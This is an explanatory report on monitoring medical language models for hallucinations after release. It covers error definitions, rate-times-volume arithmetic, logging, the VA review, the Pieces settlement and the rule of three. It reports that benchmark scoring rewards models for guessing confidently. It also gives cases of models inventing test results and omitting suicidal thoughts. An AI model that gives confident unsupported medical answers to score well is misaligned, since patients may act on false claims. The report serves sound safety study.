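# Monitoring medical language models for hallucinations after release

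## Medical hallucination and why the number of users matters

Medical language models are computer programs that answer questions about health, such as what a blood test means or whether two drugs are safe together. Some are for clinicians, while others, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, are open to the public. All of them sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce false or unsupported statements in the same confident prose as true ones. Developers test the models before release, but a typical test covers a few thousand questions at most, while the public asks tens of millions a day. Some dangerous errors therefore surface only after release, so someone has to keep checking the models' answers.

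*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) is a study of AI triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In one test case, a 29-year-old man writes that he has had routine blood tests and feels fine. He had a bad cold two weeks earlier, takes no blood thinners and has noticed no unusual bleeding. Mistral 7B, a small open model, replies that "the elevated INR" in his bloodwork might point to a problem with his liver or his medication. The man has not mentioned an INR, or international normalized ratio, which measures how slowly blood clots.

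A real patient who believed that answer might ask for liver tests he does not need, or tell a surgeon about a clotting problem and lose his place on the operating list. The model also suggested the recent cold as a possible harmless cause. That reassurance could do more damage than the alarm, because a man whose bloodwork was abnormal would have an excuse to ignore it.

### What counts as a hallucination

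A hallucination is output that is presented as true but is false or unsupported by the evidence or the patient's record. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a test result (as with the INR), a dose, a study or a guideline.

Researchers define medical hallucination differently. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include any misleading medical content, which covers almost every kind of mistake. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, distinguish three types: output that contradicts what the user typed, output that contradicts itself, and output that contradicts established medical knowledge. The invented INR doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because it has no basis but contradicts neither what the man wrote nor anything in a textbook. This is why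 the definition has to include the word "unsupported".

Three other kinds of error need separate names, because a check that catches fabrications can miss them.

An omission is something clinically necessary that the answer leaves out. In another example from Marimuthu and colleagues, Mistral 7B answered a new father who reported frightening thoughts of taking a handful of pills. The printed explanation discusses postpartum depression and his normal lab results but never mentions the suicidal thoughts. The paper classifies this case as a "biologically impossible diagnosis", which is too strong because doctors do recognize depression in new fathers. Failing to mention the suicidal thoughts seems to be the more serious error.

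Kim and colleagues list the speed at which medical knowledge changes among the hazards particular to the field. A model trained on old guidelines will repeat advice that was correct when it was written but is now outdated, and the remedy for this is newer source material.

Ordinary misjudgement starts from real facts and weighs them badly. In an earlier stress test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which Marimuthu and colleagues summarize, ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that needed emergency care. It suggested follow-up in 24 to 48 hours for people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The model could have made these errors without inventing anything, so a reviewer who compared each statement with the patient's message could judge such an answer faithful.

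Hallucinations are hard to catch because they look right. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, reserve the word for errors plausible enough to get past the person using the device. An error that a cardiologist would spot at once may therefore still count as a hallucination when the user is a patient. They also argue that an AI device could leave patients worse off than a conventional one even if it made fewer serious errors, because clinicians know how the conventional device fails and can correct for it. A harmless hallucination can also become harmful later if it stays in a record and someone bases a decision on it.

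### Why language models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but badly for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, where a wrong date looks exactly like a right one.

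Kalai and colleagues made the point precise by linking writing to sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random plausible falsehoods, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: any statement that the model rates above a set threshold counts as valid. The share it sorts wrongly then puts a floor under the share of errors in the text it writes:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

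The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays, the middle term is tiny too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Some medical facts resemble birthdays in this respect, such as the dose adjustment for a rarely used drug in kidney failure, though the paper's own examples are dates and dissertation titles.

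The second stage, post-training, refines the model, often to reduce hallucinations, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored to stop penalizing "I don't know", and they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests could outweigh all the other benchmarks.

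Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. Granstedt and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Xu and colleagues that it is unavoidable in real-world language models. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though nobody would want to use it. Under either position, a model useful enough to attract patients to a medical service will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI reported in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to Kalai and colleagues' paper, that GPT-5, its main model in 2025, hallucinated significantly less but had not stopped.

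### Rate times volume

The expected number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of answers. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in 100,000 contains a severe error, meaning one that could cause serious harm if someone acted on it. If 40 million people each asked one question a day, about 400 answers a day would contain a severe error, or about 146,000 a year.

In January 2026, OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people turned to ChatGPT every day with healthcare questions, and that these questions made up over 5% of all messages. The number of people asking health questions each week grew from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, to more than 300 million by July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

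Other services add to the total. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* gives a daily count of health questions across the company's consumer products, but the count includes the search engine Bing, so some questions may not have received an AI-written answer. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions. The tool's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, and they often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

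| Service | Reported volume | Severe errors expected at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Billions of health messages a week | 10,000 a week for each billion |
| Bing and Copilot (Microsoft AI) | Over 50 million health questions a day | 500 a day, if AI answered them all |
| OpenEvidence (Harvard Medical School) | 270 million queries in two and a half years | 2,700 over the period |

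These usage figures count different things (people, messages, questions), and they overstate the number of answers that could hurt someone. Many health messages are about insurance, recipes or exercise. MedCity News (2026) reported Microsoft's finding that nearly one in five health conversations with its assistant Copilot involved users describing symptoms, interpreting test results or asking how to manage a condition. If the same share held for the 40 million daily questions, and severe errors occurred only in answers to those questions, at the same rate, the 400 severe errors a day would fall to about 80. A severe error also causes harm only if the reader believes the answer and acts on it.

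The error rate can change as quickly as the number of answers. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the share of health answers flagged by its automatic monitors for at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The number of health answers would have to more than triple to offset that drop. But OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot convert the drop into a number of answers. The measure also counts factual problems of any severity, so it provides little information about severe ones.

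### Two ways a risk can appear only at scale

People who say that a risk "appears only at scale" may mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

A test may miss a severe error simply because the error is rare. If a model makes one severe error per 100,000 answers, a test of 5,000 questions would contain 0.05 of them on average, and about 95% of such tests would find none. A clean result is therefore likely whether or not the danger exists. Reviewing more answers makes such errors easier to find. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses from its models, which would include about seven severe errors at the assumed rate. However, those reviews helped to write grading criteria and compare models over time, and did not test one model on a representative sample of its traffic.

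An error may also be common, but only among patients, languages or kinds of question that the test left out. For example, a model might get one in twenty children's doses wrong when parents ask in Tagalog. An English-language test would miss this even with five million questions, but a few hundred questions about children's doses in Tagalog would expose it.

Triage research provides a real example of such a gap, although it concerns misjudgement rather than fabrication. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health shifted toward less urgent advice when a family member in the test case played down the patient's symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (1 would mean no effect). Marimuthu and colleagues reused the same set of test cases but left out those variants to get a clean baseline. That was reasonable for comparing models, but the study's accuracy figures therefore do not measure this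 weakness, and real patients often have relatives who play down their symptoms.

Broad coverage of languages and specialties is hard even for a large company. OpenAI's network has more than 260 physicians, who together cover 49 languages and 26 specialties. That makes 1,274 possible pairings of language and specialty, about five for every physician. Users ask questions in the pairings that no physician covers from the first day of release.

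The argument from scale concerns only the small part of the problem that is both rare and severe. Many hallucinations are common enough to show up in a very small test. Marimuthu and colleagues used only 78 cases, and their judge model (a second language model that checks the first one's answers) flagged 54 of ChatGPT Health's explanations (69.2%) for invented clinical details. The judge flagged anything clinical that the patient had not stated, including sensible inferences, so the true share of fabrications is probably a good deal lower. But even if nine in ten flags were false alarms, about five fabrications would remain, found without millions of users.

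### The comparison with drugs

Medicine has dealt with rare harms from its own products for decades. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no cases, and if one did occur, the investigators could hardly tell whether the drug had caused it. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will develop liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, children and people with several illnesses, so they have the coverage problem as well as the sample-size problem. Regulators and manufacturers therefore systematically collect and analyze safety data after a product's release, a practice called post-market surveillance.

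The comparison holds for the arithmetic, but a model's errors can cluster in a way that a drug's side effects usually do not. A rare drug reaction depends largely on the patient's body, so the cases are scattered, whereas a model's error can depend on the question alone. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, ten separate times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. An average of one severe error in 100,000 answers might therefore come from a single question that makes up one in 100,000 of those asked and that the model always gets wrong. The 400 people a day in the example would then all receive the same wrong dose. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to every free user of ChatGPT, so one such fault could reach all of them at once. It would also be easier to find than 400 unrelated mistakes, if someone is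 comparing the answers.

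## Defining a countable error and recording what is needed to count it

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The rates vary partly because the models differ in quality and partly because the studies count errors differently. One study counts wrong sentences while another counts errors per summary, and studies can disagree on whether a sensible medical inference is an error. Anyone monitoring a live system therefore needs a case definition, which is a written rule for deciding whether an output counts as an error and how severe the error is. They also need a log detailed enough for someone to apply the rule later.

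### The unit and the reference

A team can count errors by claim, sentence, answer, conversation or patient, and the choice can change the error rate tenfold. If an answer makes ten claims and one of them is a wrong dose, the error rate is 10% by claim and 100% by answer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) averages the share of wrong claims in each case across all cases. Under this method, adding correct claims lowers the error rate even though the wrong dose is just as dangerous. One wrong dose gives a rate of 20% among five claims and 2% among 50.

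For safety, the answer is usually the better unit for counting errors, because people read and act on whole answers. Counting by conversation matters when a mistake persists across answers. If a chatbot invents an allergy and repeats it in its next two answers, the team would count three errors by answer but only one by conversation. The denominator (the total that the team searched for errors) has to use the same unit as the error count.

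The team must also decide what to check the output against. For an AI-written note, the reference is the transcript of the visit or the patient's record. An answer to a clinical question needs two references: what the user said about the patient and established medical knowledge. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* used both in turn. A judge model compared each claim with the material supplied for the case, then checked any claim this didn't settle against 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. A claim counted as a contradiction if either source refuted it and as a fabrication if neither could settle it. This method mislabels a true statement about a rare disease as a fabrication if the passages don't cover it. Where guidelines conflict or don't exist, a panel of experts has to serve as the reference.

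Grading statements keeps information that a yes-or-no rule loses. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, grades each statement as strongly supported by the patient's record, weakly supported, unsupported or contradicted. "The patient has diabetes" is weakly supported if the record shows long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, but no diagnosis. CuraView treats contradictions as the main safety outcome and unsupported statements as a supplement. This priority suits a hospital better than a public chatbot, which often has no patient record to check statements against. The invented INR, for example, would count only as unsupported.

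The rule should also cover wrong answers that the model hedges, because a parent may still give a child the wrong dose after reading "I'm not certain, but". Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a non-medical competition in detecting hallucinations, classed hedged wrong answers as ordinary errors rather than hallucinations, which fits the definition of a hallucination as something presented as true. A medical monitor should still count these answers, but separately.

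### Severity, omissions and disagreement

Two teams can mean different things by "severe". *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) uses five classes from the World Health Organization (WHO): none, mild, moderate, severe and death. On the WHO scale, severe harm means symptoms that require a life-saving or other major intervention, with a shortened life or major lasting damage. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe a five-level scale at Stanford Medicine on which severe harm includes pain that substantially interferes with a person's functioning or quality of life. If bad advice left someone in disabling pain for a month before a full recovery, the harm could be severe on the Stanford scale but only moderate on the WHO scale.

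Many studies don't assess the severity of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed the risk to patients. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, have since adapted an engineering method (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis) to AI-written clinical text. The method ranks the ways a system can fail by likelihood and severity.

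The number of reviewers who must agree also affects the count. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for clinical advice, scores a recommendation as severe only if every rater does, and otherwise moves it down one tier. If three reviewers each independently recognize a truly severe error 80% of the time, all three will recognize it only 51% of the time, so the rule would downgrade about half the severe errors. That is acceptable for a benchmark because it needs cases that nobody disputes. A monitoring team looking for rare dangers would do better to investigate whenever one reviewer rates a recommendation as severe, and to keep the unanimous count for comparisons over time.

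Omissions are harder to count than hallucinations because the reviewer has to know what is missing. For a visit note, the reviewer can check the transcript. For a clinical question, experts have to list what a safe answer must contain, as NOHARM's raters did when they scored the harm of omitting an action separately from the harm of a bad action. For the new father who had suicidal thoughts, the list would start with those thoughts. The denominator is also smaller, because a missing pregnancy warning can be an error only in answers where pregnancy matters.

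Even with a written rule, competent reviewers disagree. In *CARE* (2026), a study of AI-written medical summaries, two clinicians looked for hallucinated sentences in three datasets. Among 465 sentences in one dataset, they flagged 32 and 28, and agreed on 24. Among 228 sentences in another, they flagged 12 and 6, and agreed on only 4. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 for the first dataset and 0.42 for the second. The annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* had verified correct answers to compare against, and their kappa never fell below 0.94. A monitoring team should have two people review at least some of the same answers and publish how often they agreed. Otherwise, if a stricter reviewer joins and flags more errors, readers could wrongly conclude that the model has become worse.

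A case definition for a public chatbot might count an answer as a severe fabrication if it states a dose, test result, diagnosis or source that neither the user's messages nor a named medical reference supports, and if at least one of two clinicians believes the answer could cause death or major lasting harm if the user acted on it.

### A count of 12,999 sentences

The most detailed published error count covers note-writing rather than question answering. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, for a total of 450 notes. In most experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care visits, and the prompt or sequence of steps changed from one experiment to the next. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has a note-writing product.

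Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked any unsupported sentence as a hallucination. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This threshold is lower than the one for a severe error, because a change of treatment need not cause serious harm.

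| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The taxonomy has four kinds of hallucination. The doctors found 82 fabrications, 56 negations (denials of a clinically relevant fact), 33 contextual errors (unrelated topics mixed together) and 20 causal errors (speculation about the cause of a condition). Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. The team sorted omissions by what was missing: the current problem, the patient's background (such as medicines, allergies and family history), or the information and plan discussed at the visit. Just over half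 of the major omissions concerned the current problem.

A monitor that counted only hallucinations would have missed 77% of the major errors in the study by Asgari and colleagues. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, which is true of a single error, since 44% of hallucinations were major against 16.7% of omissions. But there were nine times as many omissions in each note, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The two headline percentages obscure this because they have different denominators, which makes omissions look only a little over twice as common as hallucinations.

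The 1.47% also averages over prompts the company tried and rejected, one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another in which GPT-4 had to repair a deliberately bad note, so it is not the error rate of any one product. The clinicians' notes contained fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the AI-written ones.

For the major errors, the team combined the likely harm with the likelihood of the error, as makers of medical devices do. On the harm scale, one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic", a useful distinction when a model can give the same wrong answer to many people. The likelihood scale works less well for a large service because its lowest class covers everything below 1%. An error in one note in 200 falls in the same class as an error in one in 100,000.

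### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds small until one remembers that it applies to sentences. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so each note contained 0.0147 × 29, or about 0.42, hallucinated sentences. If errors fell independently, like rolls of a die, the share of notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

About one note in three would then contain a hallucination. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report on the US Department of Veterans Affairs by its Office of Inspector General, cites Asgari and colleagues' figure as "a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent" and gives no unit. A hospital manager could easily read this as three notes in 200 containing a hallucination.

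The estimate that 35% of notes are affected depends on how the errors are spread across notes, although the average of 0.42 errors per note does not. Errors tend to cluster because a muddled transcript or a bad prompt produces several at once. The share of notes affected equals the errors per note divided by the average number of errors in an affected note. If affected notes contained an average of two hallucinated sentences, about 21% of notes would be affected; with three, the share would be about 14%.

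In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, hallucinations clustered strongly by prompt. In Experiment 5, GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript and then write the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while Experiment 11 produced three in 25. Those 54 errors can have affected at most 25 notes. Treating Experiment 5 separately, and assuming errors are independent within it and among the rest, lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. Clustering within the other experiments would lower it further.

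Errors in live use cluster too. ChatEHR, the Stanford system that Shah and colleagues describe, lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's electronic record. Between September and December 2025 it produced 23,633 answers in 16,427 conversations. The team sampled a tenth of the conversations and used a judge model to check the 719 summaries among the answers. The summaries averaged 0.73 "hallucinations", which had no basis in the record, and 1.60 "inaccuracies", which contradicted it. By the broader definition both kinds are hallucinations, which gives 2.33 per summary. If these errors had occurred independently, about 32% of summaries would have had one or none, but 50% did, so the errors were concentrated in the other half.

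A monitor should report both the number of errors per answer and the share of answers with errors. If errors per answer rise but the share of affected answers doesn't, that suggests some answers are going badly wrong, perhaps those about patients with long records. The reported figure of 2.33 errors per answer applies only to summaries, not to ChatEHR as a whole, because the error counts exclude the 1,668 other answers in the sample.

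### When a medical inference counts as an error

Doctors' notes often include conclusions that nobody stated during the visit. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the clinical AI vendor Augnito Research, tested how much the hallucination rate depends on how such conclusions are counted. A language model wrote notes from 100 transcripts of medical visits in the standard SOAP format, which covers the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. A judge model then assessed the notes under two rules.

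Under the literal rule, any claim that the transcript did not state explicitly was a hallucination. The judge flagged "postprandial pain" where the patient had said it hurt after eating, and "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. It also flagged peptic ulcer disease because the doctor had not named that diagnosis, although the patient had burning stomach pain, had taken ibuprofen daily for months and had a father with ulcers. The second rule allowed paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw, but still required the judge to flag unsupported doses, tests and diagnoses, and anything that contradicted the transcript.

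The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal rule and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators put it at 10.4%, less than a third of the literal rule's figure. The notes were the same in each case, so a hospital that switched from the literal rule to the second between two quarters could report a large drop in hallucinations even though its model was no better.

The wording of the rule may not explain the whole drop. The second judge could also look up facts in a medical knowledge base and find support for a claim in any part of the visit. The judge and the humans may have flagged different claims, even though their averages were similar.

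The more lenient rule is also risky. It accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor had not mentioned it. The advice is sound, but it is an invention in a record of the visit, and a colleague who read it would believe that the doctor had planned for a referral. The paper's sample note also changes "smoked for about fifteen years" to a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, and the patient never said how much he smoked, so what looks like a translation into medical language adds a fact. Doctors use pack-years to decide who needs screening for lung cancer.

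In answers to clinical questions, it is reasonable to count any statement of fact about the patient that nobody supplied as a hallucination, but not an inference that the model presents as an inference, such as "this could be an ulcer".

A strict rule can still suit a particular product. ChatEHR's judge rejects any fact that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge, which probably raises its error count. But Stanford also instructs ChatEHR to rely only on the patient's notes, not on general medical knowledge, so these inferences break the product's own rules. The count is useful for following ChatEHR over time, but not for ranking it against a system that is allowed to make such inferences.

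### What to log

A case definition is of little use if the evidence needed to apply it was not kept. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard record called MedLog, which a health system would create every time a medical AI model runs. It has nine fields: a header with the time and a unique identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal working (such as retrieved documents), the output, the outcome, and feedback. Later messages can add to a record under the same identifier, so the health system can still link an outcome that emerges weeks afterward to the output that preceded it.

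For a system that answers clinical questions, seven items matter most.

| Item | What it makes possible | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | Tying a change in errors to an update | Little privacy risk, but developers may want to keep prompts secret |
| Question | Judging the answer in context and finding the topics that go wrong | People describe themselves in ways that can identify them even without a name |
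| Retrieved documents | Telling a bad source from a bad reading of a good one | They may include the patient's own record |
| Answer | Applying the case definition, and finding everyone who received the same error | It often repeats the patient's details |
| User type | Separate error rates for clinicians and the public | A job title can identify someone in a small department |
| Later edits | Seeing which errors a clinician caught and which entered the record | They expose how individual staff work |
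| Action taken | Connecting an answer with harm | The evidence often sits in another organization's records |

The prompt version is easy to overlook because the model's name seems sufficient. Asgari and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout, but a better prompt cut major omissions from 24 in Experiment 3 to 10 in Experiment 8, and the fact-extraction step in Experiment 5 raised hallucinations from 9 to 54. A log that recorded only "GPT-4" would have combined the results of all three experiments.

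In a MedLog pilot in Switzerland, logging inputs, outputs and outcomes together revealed a problem with BEACON, a model that the University Hospital of Bern uses to warn of organ failure in intensive care. As the time since the patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, BEACON's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for improvement when the data were simply old. The developers had tested for this before release and found only a minor effect, because their test excluded many of the cases with missing measurements. A chatbot that retrieves old test results could mislead in a similar way, and a log without the retrieved documents would not reveal it.

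Records of what users did after an output can be hard to interpret. In Bern, 74% of patients had a particular blood test within four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% after comparison times. The alarm may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have already noticed that the patient was getting worse. Noori and colleagues therefore suggest recording how strongly an output is linked to an outcome. Users' own ratings cannot resolve this uncertainty, since only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any.

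MedLog is still unproven for chatbots. Its four pilots covered intensive care warnings, tetanus monitoring, reports on sepsis care, and missed appointments. Only the sepsis system used a language model, which filled in a fixed questionnaire about hospital records. That pilot did show why logging repeated runs is useful: reviewers can start with the questions the model answers inconsistently. The model gave the same answer about a patient's pregnancy status every time, but its answers about infections agreed only 86.4% of the time.

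Every item in the log adds to the harm a leak could do. Noori and colleagues warn that detailed logs could help an attacker copy a model or work out whose data trained it. MedLog can store a pointer to the patient's record instead of a copy, which keeps the sensitive text inside the hospital's system. The pointer helps an investigator only if the hospital preserves the version of the record that the model saw. Noori and colleagues also recommend restricting who can read the logs, removing identities before hospitals pool data, and keeping short summaries for longer than detailed logs.

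Keeping less data protects patients but can hide rare errors. In the earlier illustration of 400 severe errors a day among 40 million answers, a service that kept a random 1% of conversations would retain about four of the 400. If it deleted everything after a month, it could not investigate kidney damage that appeared after three months. MedLog allows a compromise in which the service keeps a compact record of every answer, with full detail for a random sample and for answers that look risky. The service needs the random sample because it cannot estimate how common errors are from the risky-looking answers alone.

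The last two items in the table are hardest to record for public chatbots. A hospital can see whether a doctor changed a draft note or ordered a test. A chatbot company sees only the conversation, unless the user comes back to say what happened or agrees to share health records.

### Chat tools without a trail at Veterans Affairs

The VA allowed its health staff to use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. Staff could paste in clinical details, ask for a draft and copy the result into a patient's record. The VA Office of Inspector General warned in a preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

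The full review followed in June. The department could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The inspectors counted 135 prompts on an internal site where staff shared them. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. Nobody tested the shared prompts centrally, although Asgari and colleagues' results show how much a prompt can matter. The department also could not identify AI-written records afterward, so if a nurse had noticed an invented allergy in one note, investigators could not have found the other notes that came from the same prompt.

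The inspectors searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence about whether the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI, and staff may file a report under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chat tool had played a part. The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for such a category in 2025, and its AI lead told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

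The VA was stricter with Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to visits and drafts notes, even though the chat tools did much the same job. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal label that requires testing before release and monitoring afterward. It did not apply the label to the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines. They also wanted staff to have the tools quickly, and federal policy had directed agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas a chat tool composes new text that can go straight into a record. The inspectors' argument is stronger because most of the shared clinical prompts were for drafting notes.

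The department largely accepted the findings. The Under Secretary for Health agreed in principle to define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them. He agreed without qualification to consider using the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools and to bring AI risks into existing patient safety programs. The target date for all three is April 2027. A working group will write rules on testing, monitoring and staff training, with penalties for misuse. The National Center for Patient Safety plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it. The department also promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not specify a label for AI-written notes. Without a label, staff could report individual errors under the new category, but investigators would still be unable to find other notes that might contain the same errors.

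## What tests before release can and cannot show

Before release, a developer can run a model on a set of questions, have clinicians or a judge model mark the answers against the case definition, and count the errors. This test works well for finding common faults and comparing two versions of a model. It provides much weaker evidence that severe errors are rare, partly because a small sample can miss rare errors and partly because test conditions differ from ordinary use.

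### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes a severe error in a share p of its answers, and a team reviews n answers whose errors are independent of one another. Each answer has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants to know how high p could be without making a clean result implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

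Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a team that finds no errors in n independent answers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the team would find no errors in fewer than one such test in 20.

If a test of 5,000 answers finds no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%. At a million answers a day, that allows up to 600 severe errors daily. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is.

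| Answers reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day this allows at a million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,667 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free answers. At two minutes an answer, reviewing them would take one clinician 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The result would apply only to the version tested.

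Even a safe model could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were one in a million, ten times better than the target, it would still have about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300,000 answers. One error would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, though it would not prove the model unsafe. The team would then need roughly 474,000 answers in total, with no second error, to support the same claim.

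### An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment from their electronic records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate.

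In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using its product.

By the rule of three, a company would need to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support the advertised rate. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so reviewing one in 18 would have been enough. The 5.4 million total is not evidence for the rate, because errors in summaries that nobody checked would not have been counted.

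The advertised rate, as Texas quoted it, also has no unit. If it meant one severe hallucination per 100,000 sentences, and each summary had 29 sentences like the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study, there would be about 29 severe hallucinations per 100,000 summaries.

Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose what its metric means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor to check its products' performance. The terms last five years and include no financial penalty. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said the state's announcement misrepresented the agreement. It told HIPAA Journal it believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

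The settlement did not establish the true rate. A hospital that sees a similar claim should ask how many outputs people reviewed, how many errors they found and what they counted as severe.

### Test questions and real questions

The rule of three assumes that the test answers are a random sample of the answers the model will give in use. Making the test bigger does not help if its questions are unlike the ones users will ask.

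In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had an older open model, LLaMA-70B-Instruct, write 5,543 questions and answers from passages in medical textbooks. Medically trained reviewers found hallucinations in 1,090 of them (19.7%, 95% confidence interval 18.6% to 20.7%).

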